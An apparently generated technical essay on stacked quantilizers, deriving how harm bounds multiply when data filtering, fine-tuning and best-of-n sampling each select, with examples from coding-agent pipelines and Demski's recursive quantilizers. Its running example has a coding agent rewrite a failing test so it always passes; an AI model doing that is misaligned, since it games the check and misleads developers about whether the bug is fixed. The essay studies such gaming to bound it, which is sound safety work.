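# Stacked quantilizers: how cost bounds multiply when filtering, fine-tuning and sampling each select

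## Quantilizers and the cost bound for one selection

A quantilizer is an agent that ranks ordinary actions by some measure of quality and picks at random from the top fraction, whereas a conventional optimizer takes the single best-scoring action. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in 2015 while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory. Quantilizers are suited to cases where the measure of quality leaves out things that people care about. If the ordinary actions do little harm on average, an agent that draws from their top tenth does at most ten times as much harm on average, even if all the harmful actions are in that tenth. A stacked quantilizer repeats this kind of selection, each time choosing from the output of the previous one.

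Developers of language models often stack selections, though mostly without using that name. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers sample answers from a model, keep the ones that a checking program marks correct, and train on those. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 16,000 records of a coding agent's attempts to repair software faults, scored each with a verifier (a model that predicts whether a repair works), and trained on the top 4,000. They then used the same verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, which pushes a model further towards outputs that the verifier scores highly. Whoever runs the finished model can add best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

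Selecting training data can improve a model. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a model with no extra training resolved 59.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Training on all 16,000 records lowered this slightly to 58.8%, while training on the 4,000 that the verifier rated highest raised it to 60.6%. But the verifier makes mistakes. Given a working repair and a faulty one, it rates the working one higher about 81% of the time on one test set and 72% on another. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how such errors can affect sampling. On school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n first rose with n and then fell, because a larger n turned up more wrong answers that the scorer overrated.

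A model may learn from filtered data, and someone may then sample it several times and keep the best answer. To bound how much riskier that answer can be than the original data, we multiply the bounds for the separate stages, so we first need a bound for each stage.

### The basic terms

The *base distribution*, p, is the trusted distribution over actions or responses before any selection. It might describe what competent people do on a task, or the text a model produces before tuning. All risk is relative to this distribution. The *score* is the imperfect measure of quality that a stage uses to rank its candidates. The *cost*, C ≥ 0, is harm that the score does not measure. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, whose score has no term for causing a crash.

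Selection makes some actions more probable and others less probable. The *density ratio* of an action is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution, so a ratio of 10 means the action has become ten times as probable. Huang and colleagues base their theory of best-of-n on the same ratio, which they call "coverage".

A *q-quantilizer*, for some q between 0 and 1, ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their total base probability reaches q. If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only the part of its probability that fits. It discards the rest and divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to one. Actions kept in full have the same probabilities relative to each other as in the base distribution.

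Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get a failing test to pass. The base distribution describes what trusted programmers do with such requests, and the score is out of ten and depends largely on whether the test passes. The following example uses invented numbers to show what a 0.1-quantilizer does.

| Action | Base probability | Score | Cost | Probability after selection | Density ratio |
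| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite the test so that it always passes | 0.02 | 10 | 50 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Fix the bug and add more tests | 0.06 | 9 | 0 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Fix the bug | 0.17 | 7 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Fix part of the bug | 0.35 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the bug and change nothing | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two actions have a combined base probability of 0.08, so the quantilizer takes the remaining 0.02 of its top tenth from the plain bug fix. The expected score rises from 3.73 to 8.8, and the expected cost rises from 1 to 10. A maximizer would rewrite the test every time, for a score of 10 and a cost of 50. At q = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes the maximizer.

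### The bound, its converse and the case for quantilizing

Write p′ for the distribution after selection. By construction a q-quantilizer gives no action more than 1/q times its base probability, so p′(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a. Since cost is never negative, multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

Σ p′(a) C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) C(a).

The left side is the expected cost after selection, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base, which completes the proof. A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In the table the increase is exactly tenfold because all the cost belongs to the action with the highest score, which is the worst case. If the harm had come from the partial fix instead, the same quantilizer would have reduced the expected cost to zero.

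The argument works for any units of cost. If C is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the expected cost is the probability of harm, so the bound limits that probability. If the base produces a harmful response with probability 1 in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer produces one with probability at most 1 in 100.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, states the same bound in terms of error, so the cost is the amount by which the score overrates an action. If the average error under the trusted distribution is at most c, an agent that picks from the top fraction f overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. A designer can therefore choose a tolerable risk r and set f = c/r. The essay compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Picking at random is very likely safe, even without inspecting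 any apples, but picking the apple that scores highest on a flawed test may get the rotten one every time.

Taylor also proved the converse. If a selection method never raises expected cost to more than t times its base value, *whatever the cost function*, then no action can have a density ratio above t. If some action a* did, we could give it a cost of 1/p(a*) and every other action a cost of zero. The expected cost would then be 1 under the base distribution and p′(a*)/p(a*) after selection, which is more than t and contradicts the assumption. The table uses this cost function, with a harmful action that has a base probability of 0.02 and a cost of 50. Anyone who wants protection against harms they cannot describe in advance therefore has to cap the density ratio, and the guarantee requires knowing only the largest ratio a stage can produce.

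By Taylor's optimality theorem, quantilizing achieves the highest expected score of any method that keeps every density ratio at or below 1/q. Under this cap, no action a may receive probability greater than p(a)/q, so an agent maximizes its expected score by giving the top-scoring action its full allowance, then the next one, and so on until the total reaches one. An agent that does this is a q-quantilizer.

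Many natural compromises between copying people and optimizing break the theorem's cap. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points to algorithms that choose whichever action maximizes a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human demonstrations. Such an algorithm can settle on one action and take it every time. If the actions form a continuum, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the density ratio is infinite and the possible loss has no limit. A quantilizer keeps the ratio down by drawing at random from a range of good actions.

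Still, this optimality assumes that the designer knows the base's average cost but nothing about which actions are costly. A developer who knows that agents sometimes rewrite tests can forbid it and do better than any quantilizer without that rule.

A smaller q is not always better. Suppose that score and cost in the table are in the same units, and that the developer knows only that the base's expected cost is 1. Copying the base then guarantees a net value of 3.73 − 1 = 2.73. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 8.8 − 10 = −1.2, worse than doing nothing if doing nothing counts as zero. The best guarantee, about 3.9, comes at q = 0.6, where the only change from the base is that the agent no longer just files a bug report. Quantilizing beats imitation only when the score rises steeply enough among fairly common actions to outweigh the extra risk.

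### What the bound assumes about the base

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it is only as good as that figure. MIRI concedes that quantilization depends strongly on how its designers specify the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* directly raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone could estimate its average error.

A common suggestion is to use the predictions of a model trained to predict what people would do as the base. But a model of human text has also learned from careless and malicious people, and from fiction. Asking it for the work of an exceptionally capable expert may move it towards responses that are rare in the data, about which less is known. Selection can then make rare bad responses common even if the quantilizer works correctly.

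Rare harms are also hard to measure. If reviewers check 3,000 independent base responses and find no harmful one, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful rate is still about one in 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise that rate to one in ten. So finding no harm in a sample from the base may support only a weak bound on harm after strong selection.

*Embedded Agency* adds the practical worry that lowering the chosen fraction, q, seems to improve performance until a possibly sudden failure. In the table, as q falls from 0.6 to 0.02, the expected score rises at every step, from 5.55 to 10, while the expected cost rises from about 1.7 to 50. A developer who watches only the score would miss the rising cost.

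### Hidden rewards that can be positive

The proof also needs cost to be one-sided. Carey worked out what happens without that condition. In his *robust reward problem*, an agent's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and a hidden reward, which it cannot. The agent also has a distribution of human demonstrations. The explicit reward serves as the score, and the demonstrations serve as the base. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if their expected hidden reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations. The agent looks for the strategy with the best worst-case performance over all hidden rewards for which the demonstrations are k-adequate.

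If the hidden reward is never positive, it is just a cost with the sign reversed, and a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q. Now let the hidden reward be positive but never greater than some ceiling c. The old proof still works after a shift. The quantity c minus the hidden reward is never negative, so it counts as a cost, and its expectation under the demonstrations is at most k + c. After quantilization it is at most (k + c)/q. Subtracting the c again leaves a guaranteed limit on the expected hidden loss of

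k/q + (1 − q)c/q.

The second term accounts for possible benefits, and it grows quickly with the ceiling. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the limit is 10 if the ceiling is zero, 55 if it is 5, and 910 if it is 100. The term is needed because the demonstrations may contain serious harms offset by equally large benefits, and the quantilizer may keep the harms while discarding the benefits. In this setting, too, no other strategy has a better guarantee.

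The guarantee fails if hidden reward has no ceiling. Carey proves that if hidden reward can be arbitrarily large in both directions, every strategy other than exact imitation can have unlimited expected loss. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrations do and another less often. The first action could carry a huge hidden harm and the second a huge hidden benefit, in proportions that cancel under the demonstrations. In the table, for example, rewriting the test could have a hidden reward of −50x and reporting the bug a hidden reward of +2.5x, which average to zero under the base. The 0.1-quantilizer rewrites the test a fifth of the time and never reports the bug, so its expected hidden reward is −10x, where x can be arbitrarily large.

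Quantilizing also has no advantage when hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not. An agent can then take the top-scoring action and risk the maximum loss, or copy the demonstrations and lose at most k. Carey shows that one of these two options always guarantees at least as much as a quantilizer between them.

Taylor also raised a form of this problem. Ordinary actions have long chains of consequences, and most may turn out very good or very bad in ways people cannot foresee. She defines an action's cost as the amount by which it falls short of doing nothing, or zero if it does not. This cost is never negative, so the bound always holds formally. But if ordinary actions carry large harms and large benefits, the base's expected cost is already large, and the base is acceptable only because of the benefits. Suppose each base action has a hidden effect of +1,000 or −1,000 with equal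 probability. The net effect averages zero, but the one-sided cost averages 500. A 0.5-quantilizer then has a cost bound of 1,000, which gives no protection because no action can do worse than that. The quantilizer reaches this bound if the score ranks every harmful action above every beneficial one.

How much this objection matters depends on whether the score is related to the hidden harms. If the score is unrelated to an action's distant consequences, they still cancel on average. The objection is strongest for a very capable agent on an open-ended task, since the agent might foresee consequences that the people who supplied the base could not, and its score might reward some of the harmful ones. It is much weaker where cost means a definite event, such as a response that contains malicious code or reveals a password. This cost is one-sided by definition, because the event either happens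 or does not, and testers can estimate its base rate. The bound then limits only how often the event occurs. If the selection also removes some rare and very useful kind of answer, the cost does not include that loss.

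## Deriving the bound for selections in a row

Suppose a developer trains a model on the top tenth of a dataset and then, for each request, picks at random from the top sixteenth of what the model would write. Assume for now that the model copies the filtered data exactly. Taylor's theorem applies to each selection separately, limiting the harm in the filtered data relative to the original data, and the harm in the final answers relative to the model's ordinary answers. But if the developer trusts the original data, the useful comparison is between that data and the final answers.

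Write p for the base distribution, p₁ for the distribution after one stage and p₂ for the distribution after two. If the stages are a q₁-quantilizer and a q₂-quantilizer, then for every response a

p₁(a) ≤ p(a)/q₁ and p₂(a) ≤ p₁(a)/q₂.

Combining these gives p₂(a) ≤ p(a)/(q₁q₂). Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all responses, as in the proof for a single stage, gives

Σ p₂(a) C(a) ≤ (1/(q₁q₂)) Σ p(a) C(a).

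If one stage keeps a tenth of the responses and the next keeps a sixteenth of those, the expected cost can rise by a factor of at most 160. Each further stage divides the bound by its fraction, so the bound for any number of stages is 1/Q, where the *overall quantile* Q is the product of all the fractions. The order of the stages doesn't change Q, but it can affect which responses get through.

Taylor and Carey proved their theorems for a single selection. The results here for several selections are short deductions from those theorems, except where credited to someone else.

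The derivation uses only the caps on the density ratios, so it also applies to stages that aren't quantilizers. A stage's *equivalent quantile* is one divided by the largest density ratio it can produce. For example, a stage that at most doubles the probability of any response has an equivalent quantile of 0.5. Carey's version of the optimality theorem supports this measure because it applies to any strategy that takes only actions found in the demonstrations, including a whole stack. If such a strategy has a largest density ratio of t, then under some hidden reward it performs no better than the level a 1/t-quantilizer guarantees.

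Carey's limit for hidden rewards that can be positive also applies to the stack, with Q in place of q. In the earlier example with k = 1 and a ceiling of 5, the limit on expected hidden loss rises from 55 for the 0.1 stage alone to 955 for the stack with Q = 1/160.

If any stage has no cap, the whole stack loses its guarantee, however mild the other stages are. A stage has no cap if it always returns the single best-scoring response from a continuum, or if it can add responses that the base never produces, as a program that rewrites answers might.

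### When a stack reaches the worst case

The density ratios for any one response multiply exactly, since p₂(a)/p(a) equals p₂(a)/p₁(a) times p₁(a)/p(a). The largest ratio for the stack could be smaller than 1/(q₁q₂), because the stages might favour different responses, but it equals 1/(q₁q₂) for quantilizers when no response straddles a cut-off. In that case, the first stage keeps a set of responses with a base probability of exactly q₁ and preserves their relative probabilities. The second stage keeps a fraction q₂ of that set's probability, so the remaining responses have a total base probability of q₁q₂. Each of them is now 1/(q₁q₂) times as probable as before, and if all the cost lies among them, the expected cost rises by the same factor.

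This argument does not depend on whether the two scores agree. Whatever they measure, the final set contains a fraction Q of the base, and the responses that cause an unknown harm could all be in that set. Two unrelated scores may protect against a particular harm better than one score applied twice, because few responses would exploit flaws in both, but they cannot improve the guarantee.

The bound can be loose when a response straddles a cutoff. The 0.1-quantilizer from the earlier coding example rewrites the test a fifth of the time and simply fixes the bug another fifth. If a second stage with q₂ = 0.2 follows, Q = 0.02. If that stage scores rewriting the test highest, the agent always rewrites it, which is 50 times the base rate. The expected cost then rises from 1 to 50, which equals the bound. If the stage scores the plain bug fix highest, the agent always does that, at no cost. The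 density ratio is then only about 5.9, because the 0.1-quantilizer had discarded most of that action's probability.

The fraction q₂ has to be a share of the responses that enter the second stage. Plant breeders face the same issue when they set a minimum standard for each of two traits. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* states that the total selected fraction is the product of the fractions for each trait, but the cut-offs depend on each other when the traits are correlated. Suppose a developer sets two thresholds using the base distribution, and each would keep a quarter of it. If the scores are independent, one response in 16 passes both. If the scores conflict, perhaps only one in 100 does, and the survivors become 100 times as probable. Multiplying a quarter by a quarter would then underestimate the possible rise in harm by a factor of about six.

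### How much harm actually increases

The bound holds without any knowledge of which responses are harmful. A developer who can recognize a particular harm can calculate its actual increase. Let b be the probability of a harmful response under the base distribution. The *survival rate* of a stage, s, is the share of harmful outputs entering it that pass. After one stage, harmful responses retain a base probability of b·s₁ out of a total of q₁, so their share of the output is b·s₁/q₁. Applying the same step again gives

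final harmful rate = b·s₁·s₂/(q₁·q₂).

Setting both survival rates to 1 in this equation gives the bound. A stage makes harm more common when s is greater than q, meaning that harmful outputs pass more often than outputs in general, and less common when s is smaller than q.

The next table takes a base rate of b = 0.00001, or one response in 100,000, with q₁ = 0.1 and q₂ = 1/16.

| Harmful responses | s₁ | s₂ | Harmful rate after filtering | Final harmful rate |
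| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them pass both stages | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| They pass as often as other responses | 0.1 | 1/16 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| The filter removes 99%, and the rest pass | 0.01 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000016 |

All three pipelines have the same guarantee, 0.0016, but their actual rates differ by a factor of up to 160. In the last row, the filter removes 99% of harmful responses and 90% of all responses, so it makes harm only ten times rarer. The sampling stage then makes harm 16 times more common, so the final answers are slightly worse than the base. The later stage would have no effect on harm only if the filter removed every harmful response.

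The top row shows how one selection can make a harmful response easier for the next to find. Best-of-n sampling has a density ratio of at most n, so best-of-16 could serve as the sampling stage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only what the model already produces, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of draws. Sixteen draws from the base would include the harmful response about 0.016% of the time. After a filter that favours that response, sixteen draws would include it about 0.16% of the time.

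A tester has to measure s₂ on harmful responses that have already passed the filter. Suppose half of the harmful responses are polished enough to pass both scorers and the other half pass neither. Half of them then survive both stages, because the filter leaves only the polished responses and the sampling stage passes all of those. If the tester instead measured each scorer separately on base responses, each would let through half of the harmful ones, and multiplying the two rates would wrongly predict that only a quarter survive. Such overlap is especially likely when both stages use the same scorer, as in the pipeline of Zeng and colleagues.

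Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound b/Q is informative only when Q is larger than b. If one base response in 100 is harmful, the example stack's bound is 1.6, which rules out nothing. The bound can also be weak because the base's harmful rate is poorly known. If reviewers can only show that this rate is below one in 1,000, the stack's bound is 16%. The survival-rate formula still works when the bound is useless, but to use it the developer has to find enough harmful examples to measure how many pass.

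### Using one score or two

If both stages use the same score, the top q₂ fraction of the top q₁ fraction is the top q₁q₂ fraction. The stack is a single q₁q₂-quantilizer, so splitting the selection into two stages neither loses anything nor adds protection.

A developer who uses two scores usually cares about some combination of them, such as their sum. No density ratio in the stack exceeds 1/Q, so by Taylor's optimality theorem, a single selection of the top Q by combined score does at least as well on that score as the stack does, with the same limit on expected cost.

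Replacing two selections in a row with a single, equally strict selection on the total score can raise the mean total only slightly. Let x and y be two independent scores for the same response, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Selecting the top quarter on x and then the top quarter on y leaves responses with both scores above 0.75, so the mean of x + y is 1.75. A single selection of the top sixteenth on x + y leaves responses with totals above about 1.65. These fill a right triangle in the corner of the unit square, with legs of length √(1/8), or about 0.354. The average shortfall from the maximum total of 2 is two-thirds of that length, so the mean total is about 1.764. A response with scores of 1 and 0.7 passes only the single selection, while one with two scores of 0.76 passes only the stack.

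Plant breeders have compared the same two approaches. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* compares selection on an index, which weights two traits by their economic importance, with separate cut-offs for each trait over 20 cycles. When the traits were equally important, the index was 10% more efficient at turning genetic diversity into gain than cut-offs that kept 10% of plants for each trait. When one trait was five times as important as the other, the index was 310% more efficient. But separate cut-offs did nearly as well as the index once breeders optimized how strict each one was. Selecting in separate steps therefore caused relatively little of the loss, and most of it came from selecting equally hard on two traits of unequal value.

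A combined score also has drawbacks. It requires both scores for every candidate, whereas a stack can run the less demanding test first and apply the more demanding one only to the responses that pass. A combined score also lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on the other, which may affect actual harm. In the unit square, about 9% of the responses in the top sixteenth by total have y below 0.75, and the stack rejects all of them. If y measures the security of a piece of code and the harmful responses are mostly insecure, the stack may do less harm even though both methods have the same guarantee. For a developer who needs both scores to be high, ranking responses by the lower of their two scores is more suitable than adding the scores, and the top sixteenth on that ranking is exactly the set that the stack selects.

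### Counting selection in bits

Factors that multiply become sums when we take logarithms, so the total amount of selection is

log(1/Q) = log(1/q₁) + log(1/q₂).

Logarithms to base two measure selection in bits, and each bit doubles the maximum factor by which cost can rise. In the example, the filter contributes about 3.3 bits and the sampling stage 4, for a total of about 7.3. Information theorists call the logarithm of the largest density ratio the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) defines this way. The final output's divergence from the base is at most the sum of the divergences that the stages introduce.

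Eliezer Yudkowsky had already measured an optimizer's strength in bits in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random choice would produce an outcome at least as good as the one the optimizer reached. Reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as two bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good.

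If a stack uses the same score at every stage, every response it returns has at least log₂(1/Q) bits by Yudkowsky's measure. If the scores differ, some of the selection may contribute little to the overall aim. The stack on the unit square performs four bits of selection, two on each score. A response with two scores of 0.76 passes, but about 11.5% of base responses have an equal or higher total, so it has only 3.1 bits when measured by the total.

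Both measures depend on what would have happened by default. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several such measures, objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the number of bits can depend more on the surroundings than on the optimizer. The reader thought finding the right default distribution was essentially the whole problem. For a stack, the default is the base distribution, and 7.3 bits of selection from a careful base may be much safer than two bits from a careless one.

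Gradual selection compounds in a similar way. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes training an image-reading model in three stages of increasing difficulty. In the idealized mathematics, each stage takes the previous model as its reference, multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β), and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the response's reward in that stage, and β controls how strongly the reward counts. After three stages, the weight on a response relative to the original model depends on the sum of its three rewards. If β = 0.5 and one response earns a reward one unit higher than another's at every stage, the odds in its favour rise about 7.4-fold per stage and about 400-fold overall.

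Developers often monitor such training with KL divergence, the average log density ratio under the new distribution. The method makes the current model the reference for the next stage, so the KL divergence resets to zero each time. A developer who measures only from the latest reference would see three moderate changes and miss the total change from the original model.

#### A quantilizer as an optimizer with limited output

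A 2021 post listed in the forum index *Quantilization* argues that a q-quantilizer is in effect a perfect optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. In a long list of randomly drawn strategies, about one in 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ of all strategies, so the position of the first such strategy usually takes about n bits to write down. An optimizer with n bits of output can output that position and do as well as a 2⁻ⁿ-quantilizer. Conversely, if strategies with short descriptions are correspondingly common among random ones, a strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the total. A slightly stricter quantilizer would then do at least as well as the best strategy of that length. The post concludes that quantilizers fail as a safety measure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory.

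The equivalence is useful for thinking about stacks because each stage adds its bits to what the imagined optimizer may output. The conclusion is less convincing because it assumes a base of all possible strategies, most of which are useless, so that anything competent requires very strong selection. Readers replied that a quantilizer can instead start from a model that imitates people, and then it only selects among things a person might do. The example stack is comparable to an optimizer that chooses one of 160 fresh draws from the base. The optimizer can choose a harmful response only if it appears among the draws, so no selection rule could make that response more than 160 times as probable as it is under the base. The draws must be fresh for each request, because an optimizer with a fixed list could find a harmful entry once and return it every time.

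### Selecting twice and deciding twice

A product of fractions also appears when an agent makes two separate decisions, but it has a different meaning there. Taylor gives an example with two independent games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. If the agent acts as a 0.125-quantilizer in each game separately, both numbers are above 0.875. Only 1/64 of pairs from the base distribution have both numbers that high, so each of those pairs becomes 64 times as probable.

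The agent could instead quantilize the two decisions as a pair, again with q = 0.125. It would choose at random among pairs that total at least 1.5, each of which would become only 8 times as probable. If harm occurs only when both numbers exceed 0.875, the expected cost is 64 times the base's when the agent quantilizes each game separately and 8 times when it quantilizes the pair.

Taylor shows that the factor of 64 does not apply if the total cost is the sum of the two games' costs. Each decision then has its own cost, which rises at most 8-fold, so the total also rises at most 8-fold. This lower bound does not hold for a stack in general, because a single response passes through both selections and its whole cost can rise by up to the product of the two factors.

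The distinction matters when a stack answers many requests. In the worst case from the table, each answer is harmful with probability 0.0016. Over 1,000 independent requests, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 80%, compared with about 1% for the base. But the expected number of harmful answers is only 160 times the base's. The larger factor applies to harms that require a combination of answers, such as two changes to a program that are harmless separately but together create a security hole. The stack can be 160², or 25,600, times as likely as the base to produce a particular pair of answers.

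In longer sequences, a cap on each decision can give almost no protection. Taylor imagines an AI that either buys or sells one share every minute, with equal probabilities under the base. A computer elsewhere records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million decisions, runs the resulting string as a program. No selection can more than double the probability of either choice in a given minute, but the AI could still spell out a dangerous program, which the base would almost never do.

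The example is deliberately far-fetched, and Taylor thought that quantilizing decisions independently would usually be safe. She left open whether some assumption about costs could allow independent quantilizing and still rule out such cases. But MIRI's summary of her paper listed poor behaviour in repeated games among the method's limitations. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once would restore the bound of 1/q, but selection on each decision would be much weaker. With Q = 1/160, an agent would have 7.3 bits of selection to spread over all the decisions it makes.

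### Selection without a fixed number of stages

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Abram Demski (2020) considers a scheme that keeps quantilizing until another round would change nothing. People first supply a trusted distribution over question-answering systems and a way to score them. A quantilizer selects systems from this distribution, and those systems propose the trusted distribution and the score for the next round. The aim is for the systems to better understand what people want, including how to interpret people's feedback.

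Demski himself objects that the scheme may lose its safety guarantee. If the initial distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round of quantilizing limits the risk to c/q, and further rounds appear to weaken this limit until it guarantees nothing. In the simple case where each round selects from the output of the previous one, the product bound limits the risk after k rounds to c/qᵏ. With c = 0.00001 and q = 0.1, this limit reaches 1 after five rounds.

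If every round uses the same score, k rounds amount to a single qᵏ-quantilizer, which approaches a maximizer as k grows. Enough rounds of mild selection therefore recreate the kind of agent that quantilizers are supposed to replace. The bound is also lost if the score varies between rounds, because the base probability of the surviving set still shrinks towards zero.

Demski's full scheme is harder to bound because each round can propose a new trusted distribution. If that distribution includes systems that the original one would never produce, the density ratio is infinite and the product bound does not apply. Demski also worries about drift, because a quantilizer chooses at random among good candidates and will sometimes pick a system with a poor sense of what to value. That system then helps choose the next ones, and nothing in the scheme necessarily corrects the mistake.

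The bound might fail even in the first round. A useful system has to fit people's feedback closely, which may require a very small q. But for every system with the intended values, there could be many with different, equally coherent values. Catastrophic systems would then make up a larger fraction of the initial distribution than the quantilizer needs to select, so c would exceed q. Demski concludes that safety would depend heavily on the designers' choice of trusted distribution, and he suspects that quantilizers may be the wrong starting point.

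Losing the guarantee does not make catastrophe inevitable. In the simple case, by the survival-rate formula, the risk grows only in rounds where catastrophic systems pass more often than others, and Demski suggests that successive rounds might become better at detecting them. But this is a demanding requirement, because at q = 0.1 a round must reject at least nine in ten of the catastrophic systems that reach it to avoid raising the risk, and every earlier round has failed to catch those systems.

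## Measuring how strongly a data filter selects

To calculate a pipeline's overall quantile, a developer needs an equivalent quantile for every stage. Several stages usually come before training. A team picks the people or the model that will supply examples, discards text that looks poor, removes failed attempts and repeats the examples it likes best. Each choice can make some outputs more common in the training data than in the base distribution. For each choice, the developer should record what the team selected, from what pool, by what rule, and how much data went in and came out.

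### The selections before training

The first possible selection is the choice of demonstrators. For his experiments with quantilizers, Carey needed recordings of people playing simple games. For a game about a hopping robot, he made 1,462 recordings and a student volunteer made another 2,273. If a developer trusts these players, their play is the base distribution, and choosing them adds no factor to the product. If the developer trusts some larger group, recording only part of it is a selection. A company that tests 200 programmers and records only the best 20 makes the work of those 20 ten times as common as it was in the group. A volunteer from no defined group has no keep rate, so the developer has to treat the volunteer's work as the base and measure its harm directly.

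The demonstrator is now often another model. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent on attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K3, at tasks built from real changes to public software projects. The base distribution is then Kimi K3's behavior on those tasks. Switching to a different demonstrator would replace the base distribution, and the developer would have to measure the new one's harm.

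Quality classifiers and simple rules, such as a minimum length, determine which documents a model learns from. Outcome filters keep only the attempts that reach a known answer or pass tests. Reward weighting keeps a wider range of examples but gives high-scoring ones more influence.

Developers also select prompts. *SWE-Master*, a 2026 project on software agents, excluded problems on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. It reports that the resulting model resolved 57.8% of test issues, compared with 54.2% after training on a random sample of all correct attempts. Dropping a prompt changes which questions the model practises, so it belongs on the list. But it doesn't favour one answer over another for the remaining prompts, so its keep rate shouldn't be included in a product of ratios for answers.

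### Documents, attempts and responses

The density ratios of successive stages multiply only if all the stages select the same kind of object. A web filter selects documents, an outcome filter for agents selects whole attempts, and best-of-n usually selects single responses. Carey's quantilizers ranked complete games by their total reward, and his theory treats a whole way of playing as one action. The bound of 1/q therefore applies to complete games, and a single move in a particular position can become much more than 1/q times as probable.

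Filtering can multiply the probability of a response y in a context x by at most 1/k(x), where k(x) is the share of documents or attempts containing x that the filter keeps. The context might be a question or the record of an attempt so far. If the filter keeps every item in which y follows x, the probability of y given x rises from p(y | x) to the maximum, p(y | x)/k(x), because the number of items containing x shrinks to a fraction k(x) of the original. For example, suppose a filter keeps 25% of an agent's attempts overall, but only 1% of those in which the agent has hit an obscure error. A complete attempt can become at most four times as probable, but the agent's next action after that error can become up to 100 times as probable.

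For web text, nobody can measure k(x) for most contexts, because most long passages occur only once. If a filter picks documents and a later stage picks responses, the practical solution is to restart the product of bounds between the two stages. The developer trains the model, samples its responses to realistic prompts, measures how often they are harmful and uses those responses as the new base. The measured rate then already includes the document filter's effect, but the guarantee no longer refers to the original text and is only as strong as the test of the new base.

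The developer can avoid this step if both stages select the same kind of object. For example, suppose an outcome filter keeps a quarter of all attempts at a task, and the finished system makes four complete attempts and returns the best. Then no attempt at that task becomes more than 16 times as probable.

### Converting filters, weights and mixtures

A hard filter either keeps an example or drops it. As with a quantilizer, each example it keeps becomes 1/(keep rate) times as common, however complicated the rule. Zeng and colleagues' filter kept a quarter of the attempts, so its ratio is 4. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which describes a model trained to carry out statistical tests, reports a much milder filter. It kept 3,851 of 4,611 analyses by a teacher model, mainly those in a valid format that reached the known correct conclusion, so its ratio is about 1.2.

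Measuring how strongly a filter selects requires the number of examples entering it as well as the number leaving it. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) made five attempts at each question, removed those with wrong answers, and used a second model to remove those with poor reasoning or tool use. This left 36,592 attempts. Combining that count with the starting number gives one ratio for both steps together. Calculating a separate ratio for each step also requires the number left after the answer check.

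Some pipelines also edit the examples they keep. *Fisher-R1* describes removing leaked answers from the training text. The teacher might never have written the edited analysis, which leaves the stage without a cap. The developer can avoid this by defining the base as what the teacher's outputs would be if they were all edited in the same way.

Reward weighting needs a different conversion. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that training on examples weighted by a non-negative reward makes a model imitate the original distribution multiplied by the reward and divided by the mean reward. An example's density ratio is therefore its own weight divided by the mean weight, and the stage's ratio is

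maximum weight / mean weight.

If every reward is 0 or 1, the mean reward is the keep rate, and the formula becomes the one for a hard filter. Graded rewards can select more strongly. Suppose half of the answers earn 0, 40% earn 1 and 10% earn 5. A filter that keeps every answer with a positive reward has a ratio of 2, but weighting by reward has a ratio of 5/0.9, or about 5.6. The conversion fails if training also pushes the model away from bad examples, because the model is then no longer imitating a reweighted version of the data.

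Developers often mix filtered data with unfiltered data. If a share m of the mixture comes from a filter with keep rate q and the rest comes from the base, the largest ratio is

m/q + 1 − m.

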